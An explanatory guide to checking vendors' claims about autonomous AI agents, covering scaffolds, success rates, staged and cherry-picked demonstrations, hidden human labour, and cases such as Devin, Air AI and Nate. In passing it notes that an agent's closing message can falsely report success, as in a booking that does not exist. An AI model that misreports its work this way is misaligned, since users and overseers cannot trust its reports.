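# Verifying vendor claims about what autonomous AI agents can do

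## What vendors claim about AI agents and why the claims are hard to check

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Companies sell agents that write software, answer customers, change bookings and fill in forms. They support their claims about these agents with videos, test scores, finished projects and customer stories. Verifying a claim means finding out whether the agent did what the vendor describes, under what conditions, how often, and with how much help from people.

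Vendors use the word "agent" loosely. In June 2025 the research firm Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents sold real ones, according to Cyprus Mail's *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025). Gartner said the rest were "agent washing", or rebranding chatbots and assistants as agents. That count is now old, but a buyer can still check a product against a stricter definition in a few minutes. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used products that met four conditions. Each had to do most of a task without continuous input from the user, pursue a high-level goal by making at least three tool calls on its own, change something outside the conversation (a file, a record, an order), and handle vague instructions across related tasks.

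### Model, scaffold, run and log

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions, turning it into an agent. Many engineers call this software a "harness", and Hugging Face published a glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), because the two words had become so hard to tell apart.

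Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, describe what the scaffold does at each step. It gives the model a text containing the task, standing instructions, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies, and the scaffold treats the reply as either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If it is a request, the scaffold carries it out, adds the result or error message to the record, and begins the next step. The scaffold also shortens the record when it grows too long, and eventually ends the process. The model keeps nothing from one step to the next except what the scaffold puts back into the text, so a scaffold that cuts the wrong part of the record can make a good model fail.

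The scaffold can have a large effect on scores. SWE-bench Pro is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) that tests models on software problems. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of them in the standard SEAL scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. On a smaller coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the scaffold often matters more than the model on long tasks, when the models are of similar strength.

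Other measurements support a weaker conclusion. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared scores across many benchmarks and found that they varied about five times as much between models as between scaffolds. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found roughly equal variation on the SWE-bench leaderboard, with a median spread of 15.6 percentage points between scaffolds running the same model and 12.0 points between models in the same scaffold. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of models, since including a few weak ones widens the spread between models. The benchmark matters too. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), model rankings differed greatly between scaffolds on a web-browsing test but were fairly similar on CORE-Bench Hard. *SciWorkBench* (2026) ran four models in both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and neither scaffold was consistently better.

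A score measures a model and a scaffold together, so the vendor has to name both, with the version, for anyone to check the claim. On the SWE-bench leaderboard, three submissions from different dates used the same scaffold and model but solved 198, 277 and 314 of 500 tasks.

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to finish. The log is the step-by-step record of what the agent did, received and wrote during the run. The agent's closing message is only part of the log, and it can be wrong. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked", where the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

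An intervention is any action by a person during a run that helps, corrects or restarts the agent. Some interventions reveal much more than others about what the agent can do. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. People intervened five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent lost track of where its login details were.

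### What vendors offer as evidence

A vendor's video shows all or part of one run, which the vendor has chosen and edited. Cognition's 2024 video of its coding agent Devin taking on a freelance job is a much disputed example. A live demonstration leaves less room for editing, but the vendor usually still picks the task and prepares the accounts. A benchmark score covers many tasks and comes with a scoring rule, though the tasks may have little to do with the buyer's work.

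Outsiders can look most closely at a published artefact, such as a program or proof the agent produced, but they have to open it. In the freelance projects behind the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the picture came from an image generator, and the actual 3D model was untextured and misshapen.

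Customer stories and internal statistics (tickets closed, hours saved) are harder to check than any of these, because the underlying records stay private and the vendor or its customer decides what counts as a closed ticket.

All of this evidence can mislead in four main ways. In a staged demonstration, the vendor arranges the conditions or edits the footage so that viewers see something the system did not do as presented. An editor might remove the moment when an engineer typed a correction. A cherry-picked demonstration shows a real success but leaves out the failures. Suppose an agent succeeds in two of ten runs and the film shows one of the successes. The footage is genuine, but the checker can't learn about the eight failures from it and has to ask how many times the agent ran.

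Concealed human labour means that people do some or all of the work a vendor credits to its agent. In 2025 US prosecutors charged the founder of the shopping app Nate with fraud on this ground. The practice has continued even as models have improved. In September 2026 Meta staff announced a wider trial of phone calls by its agent Muse, which can ring a business to book a table. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*, reported from internal messages that Meta was also testing a version in which Muse hands the request to a trained person, who places the call. One employee said a tester learned of this only afterwards. The test was confidential and limited to staff, and Koebler could not establish how often a person made the call.

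The last way is to overstate a true result. A researcher at Anthropic used a team of Claude agents to write a C compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, and it could compile the Linux kernel. Kapoor and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-specified task, but as weaker evidence that the product meets professional standards. They make the same point about the web browser that the company Cursor built with agents. In such cases the overstatement sometimes comes from the vendor and sometimes from an enthusiastic reader.

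### "It can do this" and "it does this reliably"

The claim "our agent can process a refund" requires different evidence from the claim "our agent processes refunds." One genuine success, without undisclosed help, is enough to establish the first. The second requires a success rate, the share of all started runs that meet a criterion fixed in advance.

If an agent succeeds with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in k runs is 1 − (1 − p)^k, while the chance that all k succeed is p^k. The gap between the two widens quickly as k grows. At 75% per run, an agent succeeds at least once in three runs about 98% of the time, but succeeds in all three only about 42% of the time.

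Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested agents on 507 business tasks such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims, with 20 runs of each. Software compared the final database records with what the task required, so an agent could not pass just by saying it had finished. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs and completed 47.5% of the tasks on all 20 attempts. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, succeeded in 51.7% of runs, completing 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time. A vendor that filmed 20 attempts at each task could therefore show genuine footage of that model succeeding at almost nine in ten of them.

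Claude Opus 5 completed nearly half of the tasks in all 20 runs and did much worse on the rest, which also suggests that its failures cluster on certain tasks. If it had had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would have completed almost none of them 20 times in a row (0.665^20 is about 0.03%). A buyer needs to know which tasks fall in which group, and the average doesn't show this. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls for consistency in the steps an agent takes and what they cost, as well as in the outcome, because an agent that reaches the same result by a different path each time is hard to audit and budget for.

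Kapoor and colleagues argue that testing an agent on one long task is still useful as an early warning, because what an agent can do today with a large budget and some help may soon be common. They accept that a single success is a poor guide to a typical attempt when the underlying chance of success is low.

### The cost of being wrong in either direction

Such warnings matter because agents are improving fast. The Center for AI Safety and its partner Scale Labs give agents real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare the results with the work of a paid professional. The best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the test came out and on 15.8% less than a year later. The first figure was therefore too low by a factor of about six within a year, but a manager who had replaced freelancers with the later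 agent would still have received substandard work on about five projects in six.

Newer models have not removed the second danger. The research group Epoch AI tested agents on its own regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models in a further test, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

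Benchmarks can't conclusively verify a vendor's claims because they can overstate or understate what an agent can do. If a task is defined precisely enough to score automatically, developers can also train an agent for it, which inflates the results. An agent may also fail a task it could otherwise do because a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep software out of a website, blocked it.

### Who checks, and with what access

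Journalists usually have only public material to work from, and there is little of it. Staufer and colleagues had nearly the same limits, relying on public documents and correspondence with the companies. Of the 30 agents they studied, 23 were fully closed, meaning that outsiders could inspect neither the product nor its scaffold, and only 9 had published scores on capability benchmarks. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but they sent substantive comments on only four agents.

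A buyer with a trial account can run the agent on chosen tasks and count the failures, which the journalist often cannot do. How much the buyer sees of each run depends on the agent. Ten of the 30 agents provided detailed records of their actions, and another six gave only summaries of their reasoning. A trial account also will not normally show whether someone working for the vendor intervened.

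An evaluator works under an agreement with the vendor that may provide full logs, access to a model before release, and permission for tests that the ordinary terms of service forbid. The agreement may also restrict what the evaluator can publish. An auditor examines the company's records and can ask for a list of every run started, the staffing of any support team, and records of how requests were divided between software and people. The auditor is therefore best placed to rule out cherry-picking and concealed human labour. Third-party testing is rarely documented publicly. Staufer and colleagues found it for only 3 of the 30 agents, and those tests covered safety rather than whether the product performs as advertised.

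### The order of the checks

It makes sense to start with the checks that need only public material and a person's time, because any of them may end the inquiry. If the small print mentions human operators, there is little point in paying for a test of autonomy. Costs rise once the agent has to run. Anthropic advises teams to start testing their own agents with 20 to 50 tasks. The Center for AI Safety allowed most models $50 per freelance project and Claude Fable 5, which costs more to run, $150. At those rates, running each task once costs between $1,000 and $7,500, and repeated runs multiply that cost. One long task can cost less, but it comes later in the order because someone has to read the logs and because it yields a single result, while the buyer usually wants a success rate.

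| Check | Access needed | Rough cost (times are estimates) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Turn the claim into a testable statement | Public material | Under an hour |
| 2. Examine the video or live demonstration | Public material or a sales meeting | One to three hours |
| 3. Look for people doing the agent's work | Public records, sometimes a trial account | Half a day to several days |
| 4. Check the benchmark score | Public material | About half a day, without rerunning the benchmark |
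| 5. Rerun a published result | The artefact or its code | Hours to try out a program; repeating the agent's work can cost as much as the original, about $20,000 for the C compiler |
| 6. Test the agent on one's own tasks | Trial account | $1,000 to $7,500 for one run each of 20 to 50 large tasks; far less for short ones |
| 7. Set one long real-world task and read the logs | Trial account with full logs | About $1,000 and eight hours of preparation for the app test by Kapoor and colleagues, plus the reading |
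| 8. Commission an independent audit | Agreement with the vendor, internal records | Weeks of specialists' time |

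## Turning a sales claim into one that can be tested

"Our AI agent handles your customer calls" sounds like a factual claim, but no test could prove it false. If the agent fails a call, the vendor can answer that it handles other calls, or that the customer set it up badly. So the checker first rewrites the claim as a sentence that could turn out to be wrong. For a dental practice, with invented figures, it might read:

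> Version 3.2 of the agent, with access to our calendar and price list, answers calls from patients who want to book, move or cancel an appointment. In at least 90% of all calls, it leaves the calendar and the patient's email address correct without any member of staff joining the call. A call takes under eight minutes and costs under $2. Our receptionist gets 95% of calls right at $6 a call.

Anyone with the calendar, the phone records and the bill can check this.

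### The parts of a testable claim

A testable claim names a version because vendors often change an agent without renaming it. In *DuplexWorld*, Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues (2026) tested five commercial voice agents and listed each by the exact identifier in their run records. One identifier, "xai-realtime", contains no version number, so anyone repeating the test also needs to know when the original was run.

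The kind of task can matter more than the choice of product. One agent that Bhosale and colleagues tested succeeded in 20% of conversations in one subject area and 67% in another, with the same software and scoring rules. Its vendor could honestly quote either figure. Audio conditions can also affect results. In *τ-Voice* (2026), voice agents completed 31–51% of customer-service tasks with clean audio and 26–38% with background noise and a range of accents.

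The criterion of success needs the most care. The best agent in *DuplexWorld*, Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, reached the correct end state in 78% of conversations, meaning the records were right or, in navigation tasks, the caller was standing at the right entrance. It passed only 49%, because to pass, the agent also had to take the right actions along the way and, in some tasks, say or refuse something specific. The dispute over Anthropic's C compiler is also partly about which criterion it met.

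The claim has to state which human interventions are allowed. It should also include the work people do before a run, which is easy to leave out. For example, an agent may need no help during a call because someone spent three weeks writing its answers.

The success rate needs a threshold and a rule about which runs count. Bhosale and colleagues reran conversations that broke down for technical reasons, but scored those in which the agent simply failed to respond. A vendor that doesn't set such a rule in advance can blame any failure on a technical fault. Once the threshold is set, even a small test can refute an exaggerated claim. An agent that completes 90% of bookings has about a 0.04% chance of completing 12 or fewer out of 20. Confirming a claim takes more runs, because an agent that completes only 75% still has about a 9% chance of completing 18 or more out of 20.

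Vendors usually quote a price per minute or per run, but the buyer needs to know the cost of a finished task. Suppose a run costs c, a person does the same task for h, and a person redoes every task the agent fails. If the agent's success rate is p, the average cost per task is c + (1 − p)h, which is less than h only if c < ph. At $2 a call against $6 for the receptionist, the agent has to succeed more than a third of the time to save money. If the practice also paid $30,000 up front and spreads that over 10,000 calls, each call costs $5 and the agent has to succeed more than five times in six. This assumes that someone notices every failure, and a wrong booking that goes unnoticed costs more.

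Finally, the claim needs a comparison with whatever the buyer would otherwise use, which may be a person, an older tool or nothing. A practice that leaves calls unanswered at night might welcome an agent that handles half of them. A practice that could offer text chat instead should know that GPT-5, a text model, completed 85% of the tasks in *τ-Voice*.

### Air AI's advertised abilities

Air AI became known in July 2023 through a video of its phone agent. Mitchell (2023), in *The Wildest Week In Customer Experience AI… So Far*, thought the video probably did not show a live call, because the speakers agreed on a time without discussing the day. On 25 August 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, sued the company, five related firms and three owners. DLA Piper's *FTC's latest AI-washing case* (2025) called the suit possibly the first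 consumer-protection case over the marketing of AI agents. The parties settled before a trial, so the FTC's account of the software in its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025) remains an allegation.

Air AI advertised phone conversations of 10 to 40 minutes that "sound like a REAL human". Length is a poor criterion, since an agent that keeps a caller talking for 40 minutes and solves nothing would meet it. A better test would use tasks that take a competent person at least ten minutes and count the calls that end with the task done. Listeners who don't know which recordings are of people could judge the voice separately. Even three years after Air AI's video, *DuplexWorld* capped conversations at 20 minutes, so its results wouldn't show whether an agent can sustain one for 40. The FTC alleged much more basic failures, saying that the agent often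 could not place outbound calls to businesses at all and that one customer's test agent hung up moments after people answered.

To test "infinite memory" and "perfect recall", a caller could give a name, an email address and a preference in the first two minutes, then ask for them half an hour later and again in a second call the following week. The tester compares the answers with the original details letter by letter. According to the complaint, the agent often failed to take down an email address correctly in the first place.

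The claim about autonomous actions in more than 5,000 applications is the easiest to test, because the vendor should have a list. The tester picks 30 applications at random, asks the agent to make one specific change in each, and opens the application to see whether the change is there. If all 30 work, the tester can be 95% confident that at least about 90% of the applications on the list work. Most buyers only need the three or four applications they use. The FTC did not say in its complaint how many applications worked, but it alleged that the agent often could not schedule an appointment.

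Air AI also said that its agent could do "the entire job of a full time agent" (meaning a human representative) without training or management. To test that, a buyer could list everything one representative did last week, give the software what a new employee would get, and record how much of the work it finished and how many hours staff spent setting it up and correcting it. The FTC alleged that customers had to write an answer in advance for every question a caller might ask. According to the complaint, one customer spent months on a test agent meant to answer questions about a few floor plans for a building company and schedule follow-up meetings. It read aloud parts of the script that callers were not meant to hear, and invented answers to questions the customer had not scripted. Some other buyers allegedly never got access to the phone agent.

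One slide in Air AI's marketing compared the software with an "average rep" on holidays, hiring, training and payroll taxes, but it had no figures for calls completed or sales made by either.

The complaint doesn't contain a success rate either. The FTC wrote that the agent "often" failed, and cited 78 one-star reviews on Trustpilot against three positive ones. Unhappy customers are more likely to write reviews, so these are evidence that the product failed for many buyers, but not a good measure of how often it failed.

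### The refund guarantee and the settlement

Air AI's contracts made one precise claim. Customers would use Air AI to earn at least double the price of its main package within six months, or they could have their money back. The package sold for $15,000 to $30,000. The promise has a number and a deadline, but revenue depends on the customer's business as well as the software. The refund also depends on the vendor's ability to pay. The FTC alleged that the company rarely honoured its refunds. In August 2024 one of the owners emailed customers that the owners were "completely out of cash", and the company allegedly kept selling licences to resell the software, at up to $100,000 each. Some licence refunds required the customer to place a set number of calls with the agent first, so customers would have had difficulty qualifying if the agent could not place calls.

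The defendants filed their defences in December 2025, and the court entered an agreed order on 31 March 2026, according to the FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026). No court ruled on whether the agent worked. The order includes an $18 million judgment but suspends most of it because, the FTC explained, the company and its operators cannot pay, leaving them to pay $50,000. That is about a quarter of a cent for each dollar of the roughly $19 million the FTC said customers lost. Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Trade Commission filed stipulated order for injunction against Air AI Technologies* (2026) adds that the suspension depends on the defendants having described their finances truthfully under oath. The order also bans them from selling business opportunities and from misrepresenting any product they sell.

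### Questions to send the vendor

A year before the lawsuit, the Better Business Bureau (BBB), a private organisation that accredits US businesses, asked Air AI to support its claims. According to BBB's *Air Ai* profile, its letter of 11 July 2024 requested evidence for the advertised abilities, including the 40-minute calls and the 5,000 applications, and a description of how the company checked that the software worked before selling it. Air AI had not replied by the end of the month, and BBB revoked its accreditation in October. BBB published the unanswered questions, and a buyer could have found them in a few minutes. A company short of money may stop answering letters even if its software works, so the lack of a reply didn't prove that the software was faulty.

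A vendor should be able to answer the questions below quickly, because advertisers have a legal duty to hold evidence for their claims.

| Question | What a refusal shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Which version did you test, with which model and scaffold, and when? | The buyer can't link the result to the product on sale | That the result is false; some vendors keep their suppliers secret |
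| How many runs did you start, and how many succeeded? | The published successes are no guide to the success rate | That the vendor hid failures; it may never have counted |
| What counted as a success, and who decided? | The quoted percentage has no clear meaning | That a stricter criterion would give a low figure |
| What did people do before and during the runs? | The buyer can't credit the result to the agent alone | That people secretly did the work |
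| What does a finished task cost, including failed runs and set-up? | The buyer can't yet calculate a saving | That the agent is expensive; costs vary between customers |
| May we speak to a customer who stopped using the agent? | The vendor's references are all ones it chose | That former customers were unhappy; contracts may forbid it |
| May we try it on 20 of our own tasks before paying? | The buyer would be paying without any evidence from its own work | That the agent would fail; small customers may not be worth the vendor's time |

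The last refusal should weigh most with a buyer, because a trial would make up for missing answers to several of the others.

### Claims that cannot be tested as worded

Even careful testing cannot settle some claims as they are worded. No number of failures disproves the claim that an agent "can" do something, so the buyer should ask for a success rate instead. "Up to 40 minutes" has the same weakness, and the median length of a successful call is more useful. No number of successes can confirm "infinite" or "never fails". One failure disproves them, but the vendor will probably say the word wasn't meant literally, so it is better to ask for the limit, such as how many past calls the agent can draw on.

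Another Air AI claim, "the world's most advanced conversational AI", doesn't specify a measure. The buyer can ask which test the agent came first in and which competitors it beat. Air AI's slide also promised that the software got better every day, which a buyer could test only by comparing scores on the same tasks from two dates.

Customer success stories should include the share of all customers who did as well. Air AI's salespeople allegedly told buyers that some customers were making a million dollars a year, which a single customer could make true. The FTC cited a US rule that requires sellers of business opportunities who quote earnings to give the period, and the number and percentage of all buyers in that period who earned at least that much. Claims about hours saved or tickets closed can be worded the same way.

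It often helps to send the vendor a sentence with only the number left blank: "Of 100 calls like the 20 attached, your agent will complete __ without our staff, judged by our calendar." An honest vendor may want to narrow the claim, perhaps to calls in English or to new bookings only. The practice can then count how many of its calls are of that kind before buying.

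## Judging a demonstration video or a live demonstration

A vendor that doesn't want to fill in that blank may send a video instead. The viewer then has to work out, mostly by pausing the video and looking things up, whether the system did what the video appears to show and how many attempts it took.

A good example is a film by the start-up Cognition, which launched Devin, an agent that writes software, on 12 March 2024. Cognition's chief executive, Scott Wu (2024), wrote in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* that the company had given Devin "real jobs on Upwork", a marketplace for freelance work, and that "it could do those too". The film shows one of these jobs. TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks* gives its title as "Devin's Upwork Side Hustle". A month later Carl Brown, a software engineer with 35 years' experience who runs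 the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, published a video going through the film step by step.

### Find the original task and compare it with the work

The client's advertisement was visible in the video. The client wanted to use a computer rented from Amazon to run existing computer-vision models that detect road damage in photographs. "Your deliverable will be detailed instructions on how to do it," the client wrote, according to 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying*. Gun.io's *Can Devin ai actually replace web developers?* (2024) reproduces Brown's list of what those instructions would have to cover. The list includes the type of machine to rent, the operating system, how to install four-year-old software, and how to get photographs onto the machine and results off it.

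Gun.io hires out human developers, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. But anyone can check the argument by comparing the client's job advertisement with Cognition's own caption. Wu wrote that Devin "writes and debugs code to run a computer vision model", samples the resulting data and compiles a report. The client had asked for instructions, not a report on some results.

According to 80 Level, Cognition gave Devin only the first sentence of the advertisement, about running the models, and told it to figure out the rest. The client requested instructions in the second sentence. The video therefore doesn't show Devin doing the advertised job, but it isn't evidence that Devin would fail at it either, because Devin might have been able to write the instructions if someone had asked.

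Cognition also claimed that Devin could "make money taking on messy tasks". Tangermann's *The "First AI Software Engineer" Is Bungling the Vast Majority of Tasks* quotes this claim and Brown's response that the company's promise to let viewers watch Devin get paid was "just a lie". According to Brown, the video never showed Devin being paid. A vendor could easily document a payment, because Upwork records the contract, the amount and the client's review. Neither 80 Level nor Tangermann quotes a reply from Cognition.

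The run seems to have been real, and Brown called what Devin did "kind of impressive". If Brown's account is right, the demonstration was staged in that Cognition presented the run as a completed, paid job.

Which documents a viewer can ask for depends on where the task came from. If it came from a customer, the viewer can ask for the original email or support ticket. If it is a benchmark problem, the viewer can ask for its number in the published set. If the vendor wrote the task for the demonstration, the viewer should at least see everything the presenter typed.

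### Check that the files and websites exist

Part of Cognition's video showed Devin finding and fixing errors in files it had written itself during the run. A viewer could easily assume that the errors were in the client's repository, the public folder of code named in the advertisement, but Brown looked there and found that it did not contain those files.

Programmers do this all day, and Wu's phrase "writes and debugs code" is accurate if read literally, but the video made the job look harder than it was. The repository already had working programs for the purpose, so Brown reproduced the result by setting up a suitable machine and running "literally two commands". In Devin's favour, it also updated a file that did belong to the repository, according to Deveekly's *Is Devin AI Fake?*, an anonymous blog post. The file listed the versions of other software that the programs needed, and the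 client would have needed the update too because some of those versions were no longer available.

A viewer can make the same check by pausing wherever a file name or web address appears. For code on GitHub, the viewer should open the version from around the date of the recording, because people may have added or deleted files since. The Internet Archive often has old copies of websites. If the agent placed an order or filed a form, a record of it should exist outside the video. A missing file may have an innocent explanation, such as a private copy of the project, so it makes sense to ask the vendor before drawing a conclusion.

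Someone who can't read code can still search for a file name, but will need an engineer to judge whether the agent's work was necessary. Brown noticed, for example, that Devin ran a command that selected the first five lines of a file and then the last five of those five lines. The second step does nothing, though the command looks like work on screen.

### Look for cuts and changed clocks

Prog.world's *Devin AI* points out that the first message to Devin in the film is timestamped 15:24 and the last 21:41, a span of six hours and 17 minutes. Brown did what the client had asked for in about half an hour. The edited film makes the job look quick, and a viewer has to read the small timestamps beside the messages to learn otherwise.

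Devin may have spent some of the six hours waiting for the presenter to reply, which a full log would show. A slow agent may also be useful if nobody has to watch it. Buyers usually care about how much of a person's time the job took, which is hard to tell from an edited video.

Cuts matter most just before the result appears. In 2025, The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, examined the demonstration videos that the app-building company Builder.ai had released in April 2024 for its code generator, Natasha CodeGen. The footage cuts just before the finished code appears. The editor may have removed only a dull wait, but a viewer can't tell how long the wait was, whether the first attempt failed, or whether someone corrected the code.

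The easiest way to spot a cut is to watch the clock in the corner of the screen. If the presenter has hidden it, the viewer can watch the number of open browser tabs, the position of the scroll bar, and the times files were last saved. Most vendors have good reason to shorten a long recording, but they can keep the full version available, and a serious buyer should ask to see it.

### Identify what the presenter supplied

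A presenter always gives the agent something, even if only the task and a login. The viewer needs a complete list of everything the presenter supplied, including hints, prepared files, and any intervention during the run. In Cognition's case, the list would include the decision to cut the client's request down to one sentence.

Google's video of its Gemini model, released on 6 December 2023, shows how much an omission can matter. A person draws, moves objects around and makes hand gestures, and Gemini appears to comment aloud as it watches. Bloomberg reported the next day that Google had given the model still images from the footage and typed instructions, and had added the voices later. Google's description of the video disclosed the reduced delays and shortened answers, but not how the model had been prompted or that the voices were added later, though its developer blog published some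 of the real instructions. In the video, Gemini seems to recognise the game of rock, paper, scissors from a moving hand. In the real test, Google's staff showed it pictures of all three gestures together and hinted that this was a game. Gemini answered correctly, but the pictures and hint made the question much easier.

Tesla's 2016 video of a car driving itself opened with text saying that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. The video left out facts that Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, gave in sworn testimony in July 2022, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. Reuters reported the testimony in January 2023. Elluswamy said that the car had followed a route Tesla had mapped in three dimensions beforehand, a feature customers did not have. Drivers had taken control during test runs, and one car hit a fence in Tesla's car park while trying to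 park itself. Elluswamy said the video was meant to portray what Tesla could build into the system, not what customers could get in 2016.

Viewers couldn't have learned about the crash into the fence from the film. The New York Times reported it in December 2021, about five years after the film came out, citing people who had worked on the film. A viewer who wants to know about failed attempts sooner has to ask about them. A screen recording also can't rule out a hidden operator doing the work.

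### Ask how many attempts the vendor made

The words "road damage" were already in the search box when Cognition's presenter picked the Upwork job, so someone had apparently searched for this kind of job. Such selection is normal for promotional material, and both Gun.io and 80 Level treat it that way. *Introducing Devin*, an essay posted on LessWrong that March, assumed by default that all demonstrations are "supremely cherry-picked". Wu did not say how many jobs Cognition had tried.

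The number of runs matters because a vendor can film a genuine success even if its agent usually fails. Suppose an agent succeeds in 15% of runs. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025) reports that one team got roughly this rate from Devin, with three successes in 20 tasks. If a vendor starts 20 independent runs, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.85^20, or 96%. On average, it takes about seven runs to get the first one.

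Now take a viewer who thinks it equally likely that a product succeeds 15% of the time or 90% of the time. After 20 attempts, the vendor of the weaker product has a success to film in 96% of cases, and the vendor of the better product practically always has one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the viewer's belief in the better product after seeing the film:

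(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.96) = 0.51

The film raises the viewer's estimate from 50% to 51%. If the viewer had instead chosen a task and watched the agent succeed at its only attempt, the estimate would have risen to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.15), or 86%. The film would be just as informative if the viewer knew that the vendor had made only one attempt, at a task it had not chosen for being easy, but it becomes weaker evidence as the number of attempts rises.

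| Attempts behind the film | Chance that the 15% product yields a success to film | Belief in the 90% product after seeing the film |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 86% |
| 3 | 39% | 72% |
| 5 | 56% | 64% |
| 10 | 80% | 55% |
| 20 | 96% | 51% |

These figures rest on the assumptions that the product is one of only two kinds, that the runs are independent, and that the vendor makes the same number of attempts with either kind and publishes a film whenever an attempt succeeds. The other assumptions are that the footage is genuine, that the viewer's task is typical of the tasks the two percentages describe, and that the vendor has had no chance to prepare for it.

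The 86% figure is so high mainly because the calculation assumes only two kinds of product. If one product succeeds 60% of the time and the other 90%, a single success on the viewer's task raises the probability that it is the better product from 50% to only 60%.

It is also doubtful that runs are independent, since an agent's failures tend to cluster on certain tasks. Suppose an agent always succeeds on 15% of tasks and always fails on the rest. Twenty attempts at one task would produce a success to film only 15% of the time, but one attempt at each of 20 tasks would produce at least one 96% of the time. The viewer should therefore ask how many runs the vendor started and how many different tasks it tried and dropped. If the vendor won't give a number, it is safest to assume a large one.

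The 2024 number, whatever it was, applies to Devin as it was then. Cognition still sells Devin, and Jinju Hong of DigitalToday reported in May 2026 that the company had recently raised another $1 billion. Someone considering Devin today would need a demonstration of the current version.

### Agree the terms of a live demonstration

A live demonstration can't be edited, but its conditions may still be unusual. At a Meta event in September 2025, a chef on stage asked the voice assistant in Meta's smart glasses how to start making a sauce. It answered as though the chef had already combined the ingredients. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, explained that the chef's command had started the same feature on glasses all over the building. Meta had directed traffic from all those glasses to a development server set aside for the demonstration, which overloaded it. Customers don't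 use that server, so the demonstration would have revealed little about how the glasses work in a kitchen even if it had succeeded.

A buyer can prevent most of these problems by sending the terms in advance:

> We will bring five tasks of the kind you sell your agent for, and you will first see them when the agent receives them. We will run the version you sell in an account we opened. We will record the whole screen without a break, with the clock visible, from before the first instruction until we have checked the result. Your staff may help, but we will note each time they do. We will count every run we start and keep the recordings of those that fail.

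The vendor may reasonably want to say beforehand which kinds of task the agent handles, which is useful for the buyer to know. The buyer can then pick tasks of those kinds, ideally from last month's real work, where someone already knows the right answer. If the agent needs a connection to the buyer's calendar or database, the vendor's staff may have to set it up before the meeting. They should do so without seeing the tasks, and the buyer should note how long the setup takes.

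Using the buyer's own account makes it harder for the vendor to rely on prepared data, saved instructions or a special version of the agent. It also lets the buyer check the outcome. If the agent reports that it has moved an appointment, the buyer can open the calendar on another computer to see whether the appointment has moved. The recording has to continue until the buyer has checked.

A failure is easiest to overlook when the presenter blames a slow connection and starts again, because viewers may remember only the second run. Under the terms above, both runs count. If the connection did fail, the recording will usually show it, and the buyer can report that run separately with the reason, provided both sides agreed beforehand on what qualifies as a technical fault.

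Some tasks take too long for a meeting. Devin's Upwork job, for example, would have taken most of a working day. The buyer can start such a task in the meeting, leave the recording running, and review the result and the log the next morning. Otherwise the vendor will tend to steer the demonstration towards short tasks, which may be the ones the agent does best.

Five tasks are enough to catch a very poor product. If the runs are independent, an agent that succeeds on 15% of tasks will complete at least four of the five only about 0.2% of the time. But an agent that succeeds on 75% of tasks will do so 63% of the time, and distinguishing it from one that succeeds on 90% takes many more tasks than fit into a sales meeting.

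## Finding out whether people are doing the agent's work

A buyer can open the account, choose the task, film the whole screen and check the outcome, and still be misled if someone out of sight does the task by hand. The buyer will correctly record a success without knowing that a person produced it. People may do the task better than the software would have, so a longer trial can make the product look even more reliable.

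A test purchase allegedly misled an investor in the shopping app Nate. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, in April 2025. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), an employee of an investment firm bought something through the app before the firm invested $4 million. The purchase appeared to go through, and the employee concluded that the technology worked. The SEC alleges that contractors were placing virtually all orders by hand at the time. It also alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to make sure test purchases succeeded, and gave them a "VIP" list of investors' email addresses so that workers could complete those investors' orders promptly.

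### The case against Nate's founder

Nate charged shoppers $1 a purchase to save them a minute or two of typing. When a user tapped "buy", the app was supposed to choose the size, enter the address and card details, and confirm the order on the shop's website. Saniger told investors it could do this "without human intervention".

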